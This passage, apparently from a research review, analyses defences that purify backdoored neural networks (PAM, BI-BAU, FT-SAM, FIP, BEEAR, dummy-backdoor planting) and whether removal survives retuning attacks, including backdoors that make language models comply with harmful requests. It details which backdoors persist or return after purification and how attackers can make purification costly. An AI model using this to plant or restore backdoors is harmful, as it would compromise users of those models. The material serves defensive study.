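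Most of this loss in clean accuracy also occurs without PAM. BTI alone ended within half a point of PAM's clean accuracy on all three datasets, and even exact purification lost about one point on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A defender who already uses BTI therefore loses little clean accuracy by switching to PAM with the published settings.

A larger $\rho$ costs more. Min and colleagues varied it for Blended on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and obtained these percentages:

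| $\rho$ | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03 | 6.33 | 33.29 |
| 0.3 | 93.64 | 2.07 | 10.06 |
| 0.5 | 93.34 | 1.67 | 2.69 |
| 0.7 | 92.12 | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| 0.9 | 91.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers clean accuracy by two points and cuts the ASR after retuning from 33.29% to 0.30%. Min and colleagues call the results relatively insensitive to $\rho$ above 0.3, but the ASR after retuning falls by almost three quarters between 0.3 and 0.5. Raising $\rho$ beyond 0.5 gains little in this test. The retuning data for Blended contain only one triggered image, the mildest version of the attack, so a harder test might still show differences between the last three rows.

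It is not certain why accuracy falls as $\rho$ grows. It may be because training computes the gradient at $\tilde W$, but the finished model is $W$. The further apart the two are, the less a low loss at one guarantees a low loss at the other. This could not happen in the one-weight example, because the loss was zero everywhere above 1.

The choice of $\rho$ is a weak point. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for Blended and SSBA but 0.9 for BadNet and LC, and a real defender would not know which attack to expect. In practice, they suggest picking $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a threshold such as 92%. For Blended, both 0.5 and 0.7 meet that threshold, and it would have to be lowered for DenseNet-161, whose accuracy was below 90% before any purification. Clean accuracy also doesn't measure durability. The defender could compare several values of $\rho$ by retuning copies of the model on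 BTI's reconstructed triggers, but this would measure how fast the model relearns the reconstructed trigger, and the real one might behave differently.

Using 0.9 for everything would avoid the problem but reduce accuracy somewhat. The table suggests this would have worked for Blended. For SSBA, there are no published retuning results at 0.9, although the 14.23% on ResNet-50 came from the smaller step and might have improved with the larger one.

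### Computation and memory

PAM needs one forward and one backward pass for each batch, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. SAM needs two of each because it has to compute a gradient to find the direction of its step. PAM gets the direction from the stored weights, so it adds only a subtraction, a norm and an addition over the weight vector, which is little work compared with running a batch of images through the network. Min and colleagues report using four NVIDIA 3090 graphics cards but give no running times.

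BTI must run before PAM can start, which adds computation. In these experiments, BTI used 20 iterations to separate out the features that matter for clean images and 30 to train a generator of candidate triggers.

A simple implementation holds two more copies of the weights in memory than plain fine-tuning does. It must keep $W_0$ throughout, and it must keep $W$ while the network temporarily runs with $\tilde W$. Each copy takes about 45 megabytes for ResNet-18, which is negligible, but a language model with 7 billion parameters would need 14 gigabytes per copy at two bytes per weight.

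An adapter would get around most of that. Suppose the defender freezes the backdoored weights and trains a LoRA adapter on top of them, so that $W = W_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ collects the adapter's contribution $\beta BA$ from every layer. The stepped-back weights are then

$$\tilde W = W_0 + \left(1 - \frac{\rho}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)\Delta.$$

Stepping back towards the backdoored model therefore only requires multiplying $\beta$ by the number in brackets, with no second copy of the model. A new LoRA adapter normally starts with $\Delta = 0$, so the first step again divides by zero. Only an experiment can show whether a low-rank change is enough to move a model away from its backdoor.

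### Limits of the evidence

Min and colleagues tested PAM with the same short retuning attack as the ordinary methods, and they report the ASR only at the end. Their tables are consistent with PAM's backdoors returning either a little later than those of other methods or much later, just as a 5-step test is consistent with both in the one-weight example. A relearning curve would distinguish the two cases.

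PAM also depends on how accurately BTI reconstructs the trigger. If the reconstruction differs too much from the real trigger, training may move the weights until the model ignores the wrong pattern. PAM did fail against some other backdoors in later tests.

Distance is also a crude measure of what the training has changed. PAM measures $\rho$ over all the weights, and the step back makes the largest changes to the weights that have already moved furthest, whatever they do in the network. Chen and colleagues built their unlearning method to control which weights change, whereas PAM does this only indirectly, through the gradients of its two sets of images. A defender could combine the two ideas by measuring the step back only over the weights that respond to the trigger, but this again requires a good reconstruction of the trigger.

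Every PAM result so far comes from image classifiers. Min and colleagues planned to extend their work to language models, image generators and unlearning, but nobody seems to have published a test of PAM on a language model. Other researchers have taken up parts of the approach. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) applies the path analysis to models that have unlearned part of their training data, including language models. On MUSE, an unlearning benchmark, it follows the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. It also reports connected regions of weights throughout which unlearning stays effective. It uses the path only to analyse finished models, not to train them.

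*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the retuning attack. It fine-tunes defended versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on 10 to 500 poisoned samples, so it varies the strength of the attack, which the PAM experiments did not. Models defended with either of two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples. The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, a method that deletes the directions associated with the backdoor from the weights. The experiment did not test PAM. It also had no clean control, so it is unclear whether OrthoPurify made the model as slow to learn the backdoor as one that never had it.

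For some language models, matching the clean control would give little protection against relearning, because even discarding the whole adapter delayed relearning in Fu and Gao's coding assistant by only one epoch. To do better, PAM would have to move the model well past the point where the backdoor is gone, and the largest $\rho$ that Min and colleagues tried already lowered accuracy by two points on a much easier task.

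## How much depends on knowing the trigger?

A training objective measures a model's behavior only on the training inputs. Suppose two versions of the coding assistant give the same answers to everything except questions that end with the debugging comment, where one of them gives the attacker's command. If the purification data contain no such question, and nothing that the model processes in a similar way, both versions have the same loss, so training does not favor the clean one. Objectives designed to make the removal durable have the same problem. PAM's step back towards the backdoored weights adds to the gradient only if some input in the batch makes the stepped-back model misbehave. A term that rewards distance from the backdoored weights works without such inputs, but it does not distinguish the weights the backdoor uses from the rest.

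Without the real trigger, a defender has to find something that affects the model in much the same way.

### Substitutes for the trigger

BTI reconstructs a trigger by separating the internal features that the model needs for clean images from the rest, then training a generator to alter images so that the clean features stay the same while the others change. This works best if the backdoor has features of its own. The SIG backdoor uses a faint striped pattern as its trigger, and its poisoned images keep their correct labels. Zhu and colleagues found that SIG still had an ASR of 83.3% after purification with BTI, before any retuning.

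I-BAU looks for a small change to the images that causes as many errors as possible, trains the model to classify the changed images correctly, and repeats. Its objective is roughly

$$\min_W \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(W;\,x+\delta),\,y)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ its maximum size. The search finds the trigger if no other small change does more damage. But clean classifiers also make errors on images altered like this, so the search can return a change that has nothing to do with the backdoor. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, I-BAU left Blended at 46.4% before retuning. It left Narcissus, which poisons only 0.05% of the training images, at 99.7%.

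Text is harder to search because words cannot change by small amounts, and a trigger may be a whole writing style. Two approaches from 2024 therefore search inside the network. Latent adversarial training adds the change $\delta$ to the activations of an intermediate layer and trains the model to behave well despite it. BEEAR applies the same idea to backdoors in language models. It finds a change to one layer that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure", as it might when agreeing to a harmful request, then trains the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. The defender needs to know what the backdoor makes the model do, but not what form the trigger takes.

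*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) tested BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was a random string, BEEAR cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 83.8% to 8.1%, but it also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a helpfulness test marked out of 10, from 5.30 to 1.59. When the trigger was a Shakespearean style, the ASR was still 58.6% after BEEAR. The researchers were comparing BEEAR with a method of their own and mostly used default settings, so BEEAR might do better with tuning.

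### Learning and unlearning as three tasks

Zhu and colleagues' own method, BI-BAU (Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), starts from a theory of what a substitute for the trigger has to achieve. In this theory, a purified model has learned three tasks in sequence: the normal task, the backdoor, and the unlearning of the backdoor. Learning a new task can make a network lose an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They usually try to prevent it, but Zhu and colleagues try to cause it for the backdoor alone.

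A poisoned model actually learns the normal task and the backdoor together, but it learns the backdoor faster. With BadNet on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate peaked within five epochs, long before clean accuracy. To check whether the order matters, Zhu and colleagues trained the tasks separately in both orders, mixing a few examples of the other task into each phase. The final clean accuracy and attack success rate were similar either way. This supports the assumption for BadNet, but BadNet is one of the backdoors that interfere least with the normal task.

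By the paper's definition, unlearning is complete if the purified model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered inputs. The definition doesn't mention relearning but covers it indirectly, because the theory uses a linear approximation in which the network's gradients stay fixed throughout training. Under that approximation, two models with the same outputs on all the relevant inputs also respond identically to the same retuning attack. Gradients in real networks change during training, so in practice matching outputs guarantee less about how a model will respond to retuning. A low attack success rate (ASR) guarantees even less, since it depends only on which class scores highest.

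Let $W_{\text{init}}$ be the weights before training, $W_c$ the weights after the normal task, and $W_0$, as before, the backdoored weights. For every example $x_u$ used in unlearning, the theory asks that

$$\nabla_W f(x_u) \parallel (W_0 - W_c), \qquad \nabla_W f(x_u) \perp (W_c - W_{\text{init}}).$$

The unlearning examples should change the weights along the same line as the backdoor did, so that training can reverse the backdoor's effect, and at right angles to the changes that taught the normal task. Zhu and colleagues call these conditions necessary, but their proof covers only one solution, an exact return to the clean weights. Other weights could produce the same outputs.

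The conditions also conflict whenever the backdoor overlaps with the normal task. If their directions are 60 degrees apart, undoing one unit of the backdoor moves the model half a unit backwards on the normal task, because $\cos 60° = 0.5$. Refool overlaps in this way, since its orthogonality is low.

### Blind inversion

Zhu and colleagues use these conditions to derive a test for a good substitute. The backdoored model should assign the altered image $\tilde x$ to the attacker's class, and a clean model should assign it to the correct class. The second requirement rules out changes that would fool any classifier, but I-BAU's search does not include it.

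The defender has no clean model to check this with. Both the altered images and the clean model are unknown, and only the correct labels are given. Estimating a hidden input and the process that acted on it together is called blind inversion. BI-BAU solves the problem by alternating between the two, in the manner of the expectation-maximization algorithm from statistics, with the model under purification as its current estimate of the clean one:

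1. Take a batch of clean images. The defender has 5% of the clean training data.
2. Search for a small change to each image that makes the backdoored model choose the attacker's class while the current model still gives the correct one. The search takes 20 gradient steps and can change each pixel by at most 25 on a scale of 255.
3. Train the current model to give the correct labels for the changed images and for the clean ones.
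4. Repeat with the updated model.

At first, the current model is identical to the backdoored model, so no image can meet both requirements in step 2. The search becomes more useful as the two models diverge, but a poor start could send it in the wrong direction.

Step 2 also controls how the change affects the model's internal features. One term in the search is

$$-\cos\left(\beta + k\cdot\frac{\pi}{2}\right),$$

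where $\beta$ is the angle between the change in the features and the original features, and $k$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The term is largest at $\beta = 180° - 90°k$. With $k = 1$, the search favours changes at right angles to the clean features. Smaller values favour changes that work against those features, which brings out backdoors entangled with them but damages the normal task.

The loss in step 3 includes two further terms:

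$$\frac{\gamma_1}{1 + (W_0-W)^\top F_u\,(W_0-W)} \;+\; \gamma_2\,(W_0-W)^\top F_c\,(W_0-W).$$

$F_u$ and $F_c$ are Fisher information matrices, which estimate how much each weight matters for the changed images and the clean images, respectively. The first term falls as the weights that matter for the changed images move away from their backdoored values. The second keeps the weights that matter for clean images in place. BI-BAU rewards distance, like the terms that Siddiqui and colleagues added, but only for selected weights. This is closer to what Chen and colleagues found to predict durability in language models. The reward levels off as the distance grows, so it does not keep pushing the weights further away.

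The targeted version of BI-BAU requires the attacker's target class. An untargeted version accepts any wrong answer from the backdoored model. The results below are for the untargeted version unless otherwise stated.

### Results after retuning

Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU and PAM on CIFAR-10 with the same retuning test they used for their models trained on the real trigger. The retuning data contained five triggered images for BadNet, WaNet, IAD and ISSBA, one for Blended, and two for each of the other attacks. They report adding clean data equal to 0.02% of the training set, or 10 images. Min and colleagues used about 1,000 images, or 2%, so the 0.02% figure may be a mistake.

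Some of the backdoors are new here. WaNet slightly warps the image, and IAD uses a different trigger for each image. Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch leave some of the triggered training images correctly labelled, which makes the backdoor harder to separate from the normal task. ISSBA is the attack called SSBA in the earlier tables. The table gives the ASR in per cent, before and after retuning.

| Backdoor | Real trigger | PAM | BI-BAU |
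|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 58.1 | 2.7 → 3.6 |
| Blended | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 20.0 | 0.1 → 4.3 |
| WaNet | 0.3 → 0.1 | 20.3 → 19.4 | 1.3 → 12.8 |
| Refool | 2.6 → 70.8 | 6.7 → 82.5 | 1.4 → 11.6 |
| IAD | 1.0 → 0.8 | 8.3 → 9.6 | 3.8 → 7.0 |
| ISSBA | 0.0 → 26.1 | 5.8 → 1.9 | 2.1 → 7.0 |
| SIG | 0.0 → 0.0 | 4.0 → 69.6 | 0.5 → 33.8 |
| Narcissus | 0.5 → 2.6 | 0.0 → 72.7 | 9.9 → 20.9 |
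| Adap-Blend | 0.0 → 0.0 | 54.7 → 72.5 | 2.5 → 4.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.0 → 0.0 | 28.4 → 45.6 | 14.9 → 19.0 |
| Average | 0.4 → 10.04 | 12.9 → 45.18 | 3.9 → 12.48 |

Knowing the trigger is a large advantage for most backdoors. Across eight of the ten, the average after retuning is 0.4% with the real trigger and 13.3% with BI-BAU. Zhu and colleagues present the averages across all ten, 10.04% and 12.48%, as close, but almost all of the 10.04% comes from the other two backdoors, Refool and ISSBA.

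Clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.4% with the real trigger, 84.2% with BI-BAU and 83.1% with PAM. The query-based reactivation attack, which does not change the model's weights, had an average attack success rate of 1.5% with the real trigger, 5.8% with BI-BAU and 30.7% with PAM.

Results varied more across other models and datasets. One model was a vision transformer, the image half of CLIP (which matches pictures with captions), trained further on poisoned CIFAR-10. After retuning, attack success averaged 18.45% with the targeted version of BI-BAU and 19.30% with the untargeted one. With the targeted version, BadNet returned to only 0.8% and IAD to 47.7%. With the untargeted version, BadNet returned to 55.0% and IAD to 10.4%. Clean accuracy fell by 5.7 points with the targeted version and 8.1 with the untargeted one. Zhu and colleagues list no results for PAM or the real trigger on this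 model.

On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, using the real trigger gave an average of 4.2%, compared with 13.5% for targeted BI-BAU, 31.9% for untargeted BI-BAU and 64.6% for PAM. BI-BAU is the better of the two practical methods here, but the untargeted version does not reliably remove these backdoors, with SIG at 96.7% and Narcissus at 66.7%.

All these results come from the team that designed BI-BAU, and the tables include no measure of spread. Another run of BI-BAU in the same paper ended with ISSBA at 2.5% instead of 7.0%, so gaps of a few points mean little. An independent replication would be particularly useful for the comparison with PAM.

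### Where PAM fails

Zhu and colleagues write that PAM holds against BadNet, WaNet and IAD but not against Refool, SIG and Narcissus. After retuning, Refool's attack success rate returned to at least 82% on all three datasets, and SIG's to between 52% and 97%. Narcissus reached 73% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The successes are less consistent, since each of the three attacks came back on one dataset. BadNet returned to 58.1% on CIFAR-10, WaNet to 97.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, and IAD to 78.8% on GTSRB, a set of road-sign photographs on which the team used a different network, VGG19. WaNet's 19.4% on CIFAR-10 was also hardly a success, because PAM had left it at 20.3% before retuning.

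The BadNet figure is hard to reconcile with the much lower ones Min and colleagues obtained for PAM in a similar setting. The new test used twice as much poison. Zhu and colleagues also do not report their step length $\rho$, which strongly affects PAM's durability.

They explain the failures by PAM's dependence on BTI, which cannot reconstruct a trigger whose features are mixed up with those of the normal task. They attribute this to low orthogonality or low linearity (how close the model's response to the trigger is to a linear function). The explanation fits Adap-Blend well, since PAM with the reconstructed trigger left its ASR at 54.7% even before retuning, while the real trigger brought it to zero and kept it there. It also plausibly fits SIG and Narcissus, though for these the reconstructed triggers were good enough to switch the backdoor off, and it came back only after retuning.

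Refool, by contrast, came back even after training on the real trigger, so a perfect reconstruction might have helped PAM very little. BI-BAU kept Refool at 11.6% without the real trigger, which suggests that BI-BAU's durability comes partly from something other than better examples.

An experiment with parts of BI-BAU removed gives some support for this. On BadNet, Refool, IAD and ISSBA, plain adversarial training averaged an ASR of 5.3% before retuning and 65.7% after. When Zhu and colleagues added one term that steers the features in step 2 and another that rewards distance from the backdoored weights, the average after retuning fell to 6.8%. Because they added both terms at once, it is unclear whether the improvement came mainly from the altered images becoming better stand-ins for the trigger or from the movement of the weights. Adding the distance term to training on the real trigger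 would help to separate these explanations, especially for Refool.

### What BI-BAU still has to know

The published settings vary with the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues used $k = 0.8$ for most backdoors, 0.4 for Refool, and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the two Adap attacks. By the formula above, these values make the search favour feature changes at 108, 144 and 162 degrees to the clean features, respectively. For the harder backdoors, they also cut $\gamma_2$, the weight of the term that protects the normal task, from 1 to 0.01 and raised the learning rate fivefold.

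A defender who does not know the trigger would not know which settings to use. The defender could use the strongest settings in every case, but lowering $k$ reduces clean accuracy, and there is no full set of results for a single choice of settings.

An attacker can also make this trade-off worse. Zhu and colleagues built stronger versions of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch that pull the features of triggered images towards those of the attacker's class during poisoning. Against these attacks, BI-BAU kept the average ASR after retuning at 7.7%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. Many users would reject a classifier that had lost so much accuracy, so the attacker could still make purification impractical.

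### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A language-model defender can use a different substitute, a second backdoor with a known trigger. Iwahana and colleagues first checked whether different triggers affect a model in similar ways. For a trigger $t$, they measured the average change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$,

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big),$$

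and compared these changes across triggers that all made the model comply with harmful requests. From the middle layers on, triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted words, had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. An inserted word and a writing style or sentence structure still reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The defense plants a backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", using 200 harmful requests with harmful answers and 200 with refusals. It then fine-tunes the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". Both steps use LoRA and together take less than nine minutes on one graphics card. The table shows the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for triggers the defense never used. ASR is the percentage of 99 harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

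| Unknown trigger | Backdoored model | Refusal training alone | BEEAR | Planting and removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 58.6 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 16.2 | 2.0 |

Helpfulness scores stayed about the same or rose slightly. Part of the effect might come from training the model to refuse more often, but the method also worked on Mistral-7B-Instruct for a backdoor that puts an insult before harmless answers, which doesn't involve refusal. The contribution of the planting itself is less clear, because the model with the random-string backdoor already complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic" before anyone planted that trigger, and Iwahana and colleagues did not try the removal step alone.

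The defender still has to know what the hidden backdoor does. When the planted backdoor produced the insult and the hidden one produced harmful compliance, the hidden backdoor's attack success rate fell only from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and did not fall on Mistral.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found more transfer between different behaviours. They studied six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with up to eight backdoors. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured the ASR for all the others.

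In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either of the case triggers also removed the French backdoor, while the same amount of training on clean text alone did not. The backdoors triggered by fixed sentences were much more persistent, with an attack success rate near 100% after almost any other backdoor was removed. In the Gaperon models, whose developers had inserted the French and German backdoors during the original training, removing either one removed the other.

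All the triggers that Bouger and colleagues inserted consist of three unusual words, and they acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore that pattern. An attacker's trigger might look quite different. The researchers could predict transfer well by measuring the distance between the activation changes from one removal and those from removing the target backdoor directly. Across all backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, this distance had a mean rank correlation of 0.93 with the remaining ASR. But computing it requires the target trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed, so a defender cannot use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

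Neither paper's main experiments include a retuning attack, so their low ASRs are evidence that the backdoor is suppressed, but not that it is hard to relearn. Such a test is especially important for the planting method, because it trains the unwanted behaviour into the model a second time and then relies on ordinary fine-tuning to suppress it. Backdoors suppressed that way have often been easy to relearn.

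## Does training for flat minima make removal last?

Sharpness-aware training can be used without knowing the trigger. The versions that defenders use against backdoors mostly train on a small set of clean examples and look for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. This may not stop an attacker from retraining the model to restore the backdoor, because the loss that stays low is usually the loss on clean examples, and the attacker can restore the backdoor without raising it.

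### Sharpness and SAM

The sharpness of a loss $L$ at the weights $w$ is the largest rise in the loss within a distance $\rho$:

$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w).$$

A minimum with low sharpness is flat. Suppose a model has one weight and its loss is $\tfrac12 a w^2$, which is zero at $w=0$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the sharpness there is 0.005 if $a = 1$ and 0.5 if $a = 100$. Ordinary training would not favor the flatter minimum, because the loss is zero at both.

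Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, proposed minimizing the loss and its sharpness together. Their sum is the loss at the worst nearby weights, so the objective of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The last term is ordinary weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly. Finding the worst point exactly would require a separate search at every step. Foret and colleagues instead treat the loss near $w$ as a straight slope, $L(w+\epsilon)\approx L(w)+\epsilon^\top\nabla L(w)$. The worst change of length $\rho$ then points directly uphill:

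$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert}.$$

Each update computes the gradient at $w$, moves uphill to $w+\hat\epsilon$, computes a second gradient there, and uses that second gradient to update $w$. An exact derivative would also account for how $\hat\epsilon$ changes with $w$. Foret and colleagues leave that part out, and their results got worse when they included it in a first experiment.

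The second gradient roughly doubles the computation for each batch, so Foret and colleagues allowed their ordinary models twice as many epochs. SAM still lowered the test error of a WideResNet, an image classifier, from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10. They designed SAM to improve accuracy on new inputs, not to resist an attacker.

### Two uses of weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation means changing a model's weights in the direction that does the most damage. Some backdoor defenses use it to find suspicious neurons, and others use it to train the whole model.

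ANP, the pruning method from the retuning tests, assumes that the neurons behind a backdoor are unusually sensitive to perturbation. Using clean images, it alternates between perturbing the neurons to raise the loss and adjusting a mask over them to lower it, then prunes the neurons whose mask values fall below a threshold. It uses the perturbation only to find which neurons to prune, and the surviving neurons keep the weights they had in the backdoored model. If the pruning misses part of the backdoor, that part remains unchanged.

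*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) objects that the right threshold can depend on the dataset and the attack. Published results for ANP do vary widely. On CIFAR-10 with the SIG backdoor, that paper reports an ASR of 2.04% after ANP, whereas *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports 97.24%. Min and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 and kept the result with the best combination of low ASR and high clean accuracy. A real defender could not choose a threshold this way, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger.

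The 2023 paper's own method, FT-SAM, perturbs the weights during training instead and prunes nothing. Plain fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training images lowered the Blended backdoor's attack success rate only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The backdoored model already classified the clean images well, so its gradients were small and its weights hardly moved. FT-SAM computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, where the loss is higher.

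FT-SAM also makes the perturbation larger for larger weights, because neurons involved in the backdoor tended to have large weights. Its objective is

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon), \qquad T_w=\mathrm{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|),$$

and the one-step approximation becomes

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,\nabla L(w)}{\lVert T_w\nabla L(w)\rVert}.$$

Because the perturbation scales with the square of the weight, a weight of 2 receives a perturbation 400 times as big as a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient.

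Across ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM lowered the average ASR from 95.71% to 2.47%. Plain fine-tuning lowered it only to 38.81%, and ANP to 30.12%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10% because two of the backdoors had damaged the original model's accuracy and purification repaired it. For the other eight, clean accuracy fell by about half a point on average. All these figures describe the model immediately after purification.

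### Are backdoored models sharper?

The original argument for FT-SAM was based on the size of backdoor neurons. Karim and colleagues give a more general reason to expect flat minima to help. They argue that a backdoored model reaches a sharper minimum than a clean model because it has to fit clean and poisoned data at once.

They measured sharpness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions. The largest is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and the trace is the sum of them all. On CIFAR-10, they tracked the largest eigenvalue during training for a clean model and for models with four kinds of backdoor. After 100 epochs, when clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) had nearly levelled off, the backdoored models were clearly sharper than the clean one.

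They also give a theorem, but it supports the claim less well than the measurements do. It bounds how fast the gradient can change as the weights change. If this rate is at most $L_c$ on clean samples and at most $L_b$ on poisoned ones, then for the overall loss of a backdoored model it is at most $L_b$, which is larger than $L_c$. This is only an upper limit on the curvature, and a backdoored model might stay far below it, so the theorem allows sharper minima but doesn't prove that they occur.

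Karim and colleagues' purification method, Fisher Information guided Purification (FIP), penalizes sharpness directly. The Hessian of a large network is too expensive to compute at each step, so they use the Fisher information matrix $F$ in its place. Its trace is the average squared length of the gradient for one example:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\lVert\nabla_w\log f_w(x)_y\rVert^2\big],$$

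where $f_w(x)_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. They argue that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most its trace, and that the trace of $F$ approximates this. The first step holds only if the negative eigenvalues do not outweigh the rest, as at a minimum, where there are none. During training there is no such guarantee.

The full objective is

$$\min_w\ L(w)+\eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)+\frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i \bar F_{ii}\,(w_i-w_{0,i})^2.$$

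Here $w_0$ stands for the backdoored weights, and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the strength of the two penalties. $\bar F$ is the Fisher matrix of the backdoored model on clean data. The last term therefore holds in place the weights that matter most for clean images and lets the others move freely. One of the terms in BI-BAU has a similar effect.

Part of the motivation was speed, since SAM processes every batch twice. A faster version of FIP leaves most of each weight matrix fixed and trains only its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. For a convolutional layer with 5-by-5 filters, 128 input channels and 256 output channels, this reduces the number of trainable values from 819,200 to 256. Karim and colleagues report that this version makes purification almost five times faster.

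Across 14 backdoors on CIFAR-10, FIP lowered the ASR by an average of 95.86 points and clean accuracy by 2.28 points. In the same tests, FT-SAM lowered the ASR by 94.29 points and clean accuracy by 4.53, a much larger accuracy loss than the FT-SAM paper reported. Both methods removed almost all of the measurable backdoor behaviour, so FIP's main advantage here is that it preserves more clean accuracy. None of these results were measured after retraining on triggered images.

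### The clean loss can be flat while the backdoor remains

Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$. Its clean loss is $(u-1)^2$, and the backdoor works whenever $v$ is above 0.5. The backdoored model starts at $u=0.8$ and $v=1$. A defender fine-tunes it on clean data using SAM, with $\rho=0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1.

The clean gradient is $(2(u-1),\,0)=(-0.4,\,0)$. The uphill step changes only $u$, from 0.8 to 0.7, where the gradient is $(-0.6,\,0)$. The update therefore raises $u$ to 0.86 and leaves $v$ at 1. Later updates don't change $v$ either, because the clean loss is flat in that direction. SAM has no sharpness to reduce there, so it leaves the backdoor intact.

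FT-SAM perturbs larger weights more, but this makes no difference to $v$, because the perturbation of $v$ is $v^2$ times a gradient of zero. The sharpness penalty in FIP doesn't affect $v$ either, because it consists of clean gradients. Only weight decay would shrink $v$, and it would do so whether or not $v$ had anything to do with a backdoor.

Real networks do not fully separate the two tasks. FT-SAM lowers the ASR in practice, so clean training under perturbation must affect at least some weights that the backdoor uses. But the clean loss does not determine how far those weights should move. Suppose one purification method leaves $v$ at 0.45 and another leaves it at 0. Neither model shows the backdoor, and their clean losses are identical and equally flat.

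An attacker fine-tunes both models on triggered examples with the loss $(1-v)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. In the first model, $v$ rises from 0.45 to 0.56 in one step, which passes 0.5 and restores the backdoor. In the second, $v$ reaches 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49 over the first three steps and passes 0.5 on the fourth. A defender could not have told the two models apart by their clean accuracy or clean sharpness.

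This fits what happened when Min and colleagues retuned models purified with FT-SAM. BadNet returned completely, and the other backdoors mostly did too. With 10% poisoning, Blended came back to only 32.16%, but that was still well above the clean control. The experiment shows that training for a flat clean loss was not enough to make removal last, but it does not show that the weights behaved as in the two-weight example.

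Flatness might even help the attacker a little. A model with a flat clean loss can keep its clean accuracy under small weight changes, including those made by a retuning attack. The attacker would then need fewer clean examples to hide any loss of accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Flattening the forgetting loss

Training can also apply SAM to the loss that measures removal. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* to make language models forget knowledge of hazardous biology, news articles and books. They were not removing a backdoor, so there was no trigger.

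Their unlearning problem has two sets of text. The forget set $D_f$ contains what the model should lose, and the retain set $D_r$ contains ordinary material. The forgetting loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model does badly on the forget set, while $\ell_r$ is the usual training loss on the retain set. A relearning attack tries to raise $\ell_f$ again by changing the weights, so the defender can train against the worst small change:

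$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta;D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta;D_r).$$

To a first approximation, the forgetting part of this objective equals

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert.$$

Training therefore also lowers the gradient of the forgetting loss, which limits how much forgetting an attacker can undo with a short step. Only the forgetting loss uses the perturbation, so each update computes two gradients on the forget set and one on the retain set. Ordinary unlearning computes one on each. If the batches are the same size, each update therefore takes about 50% more computation.

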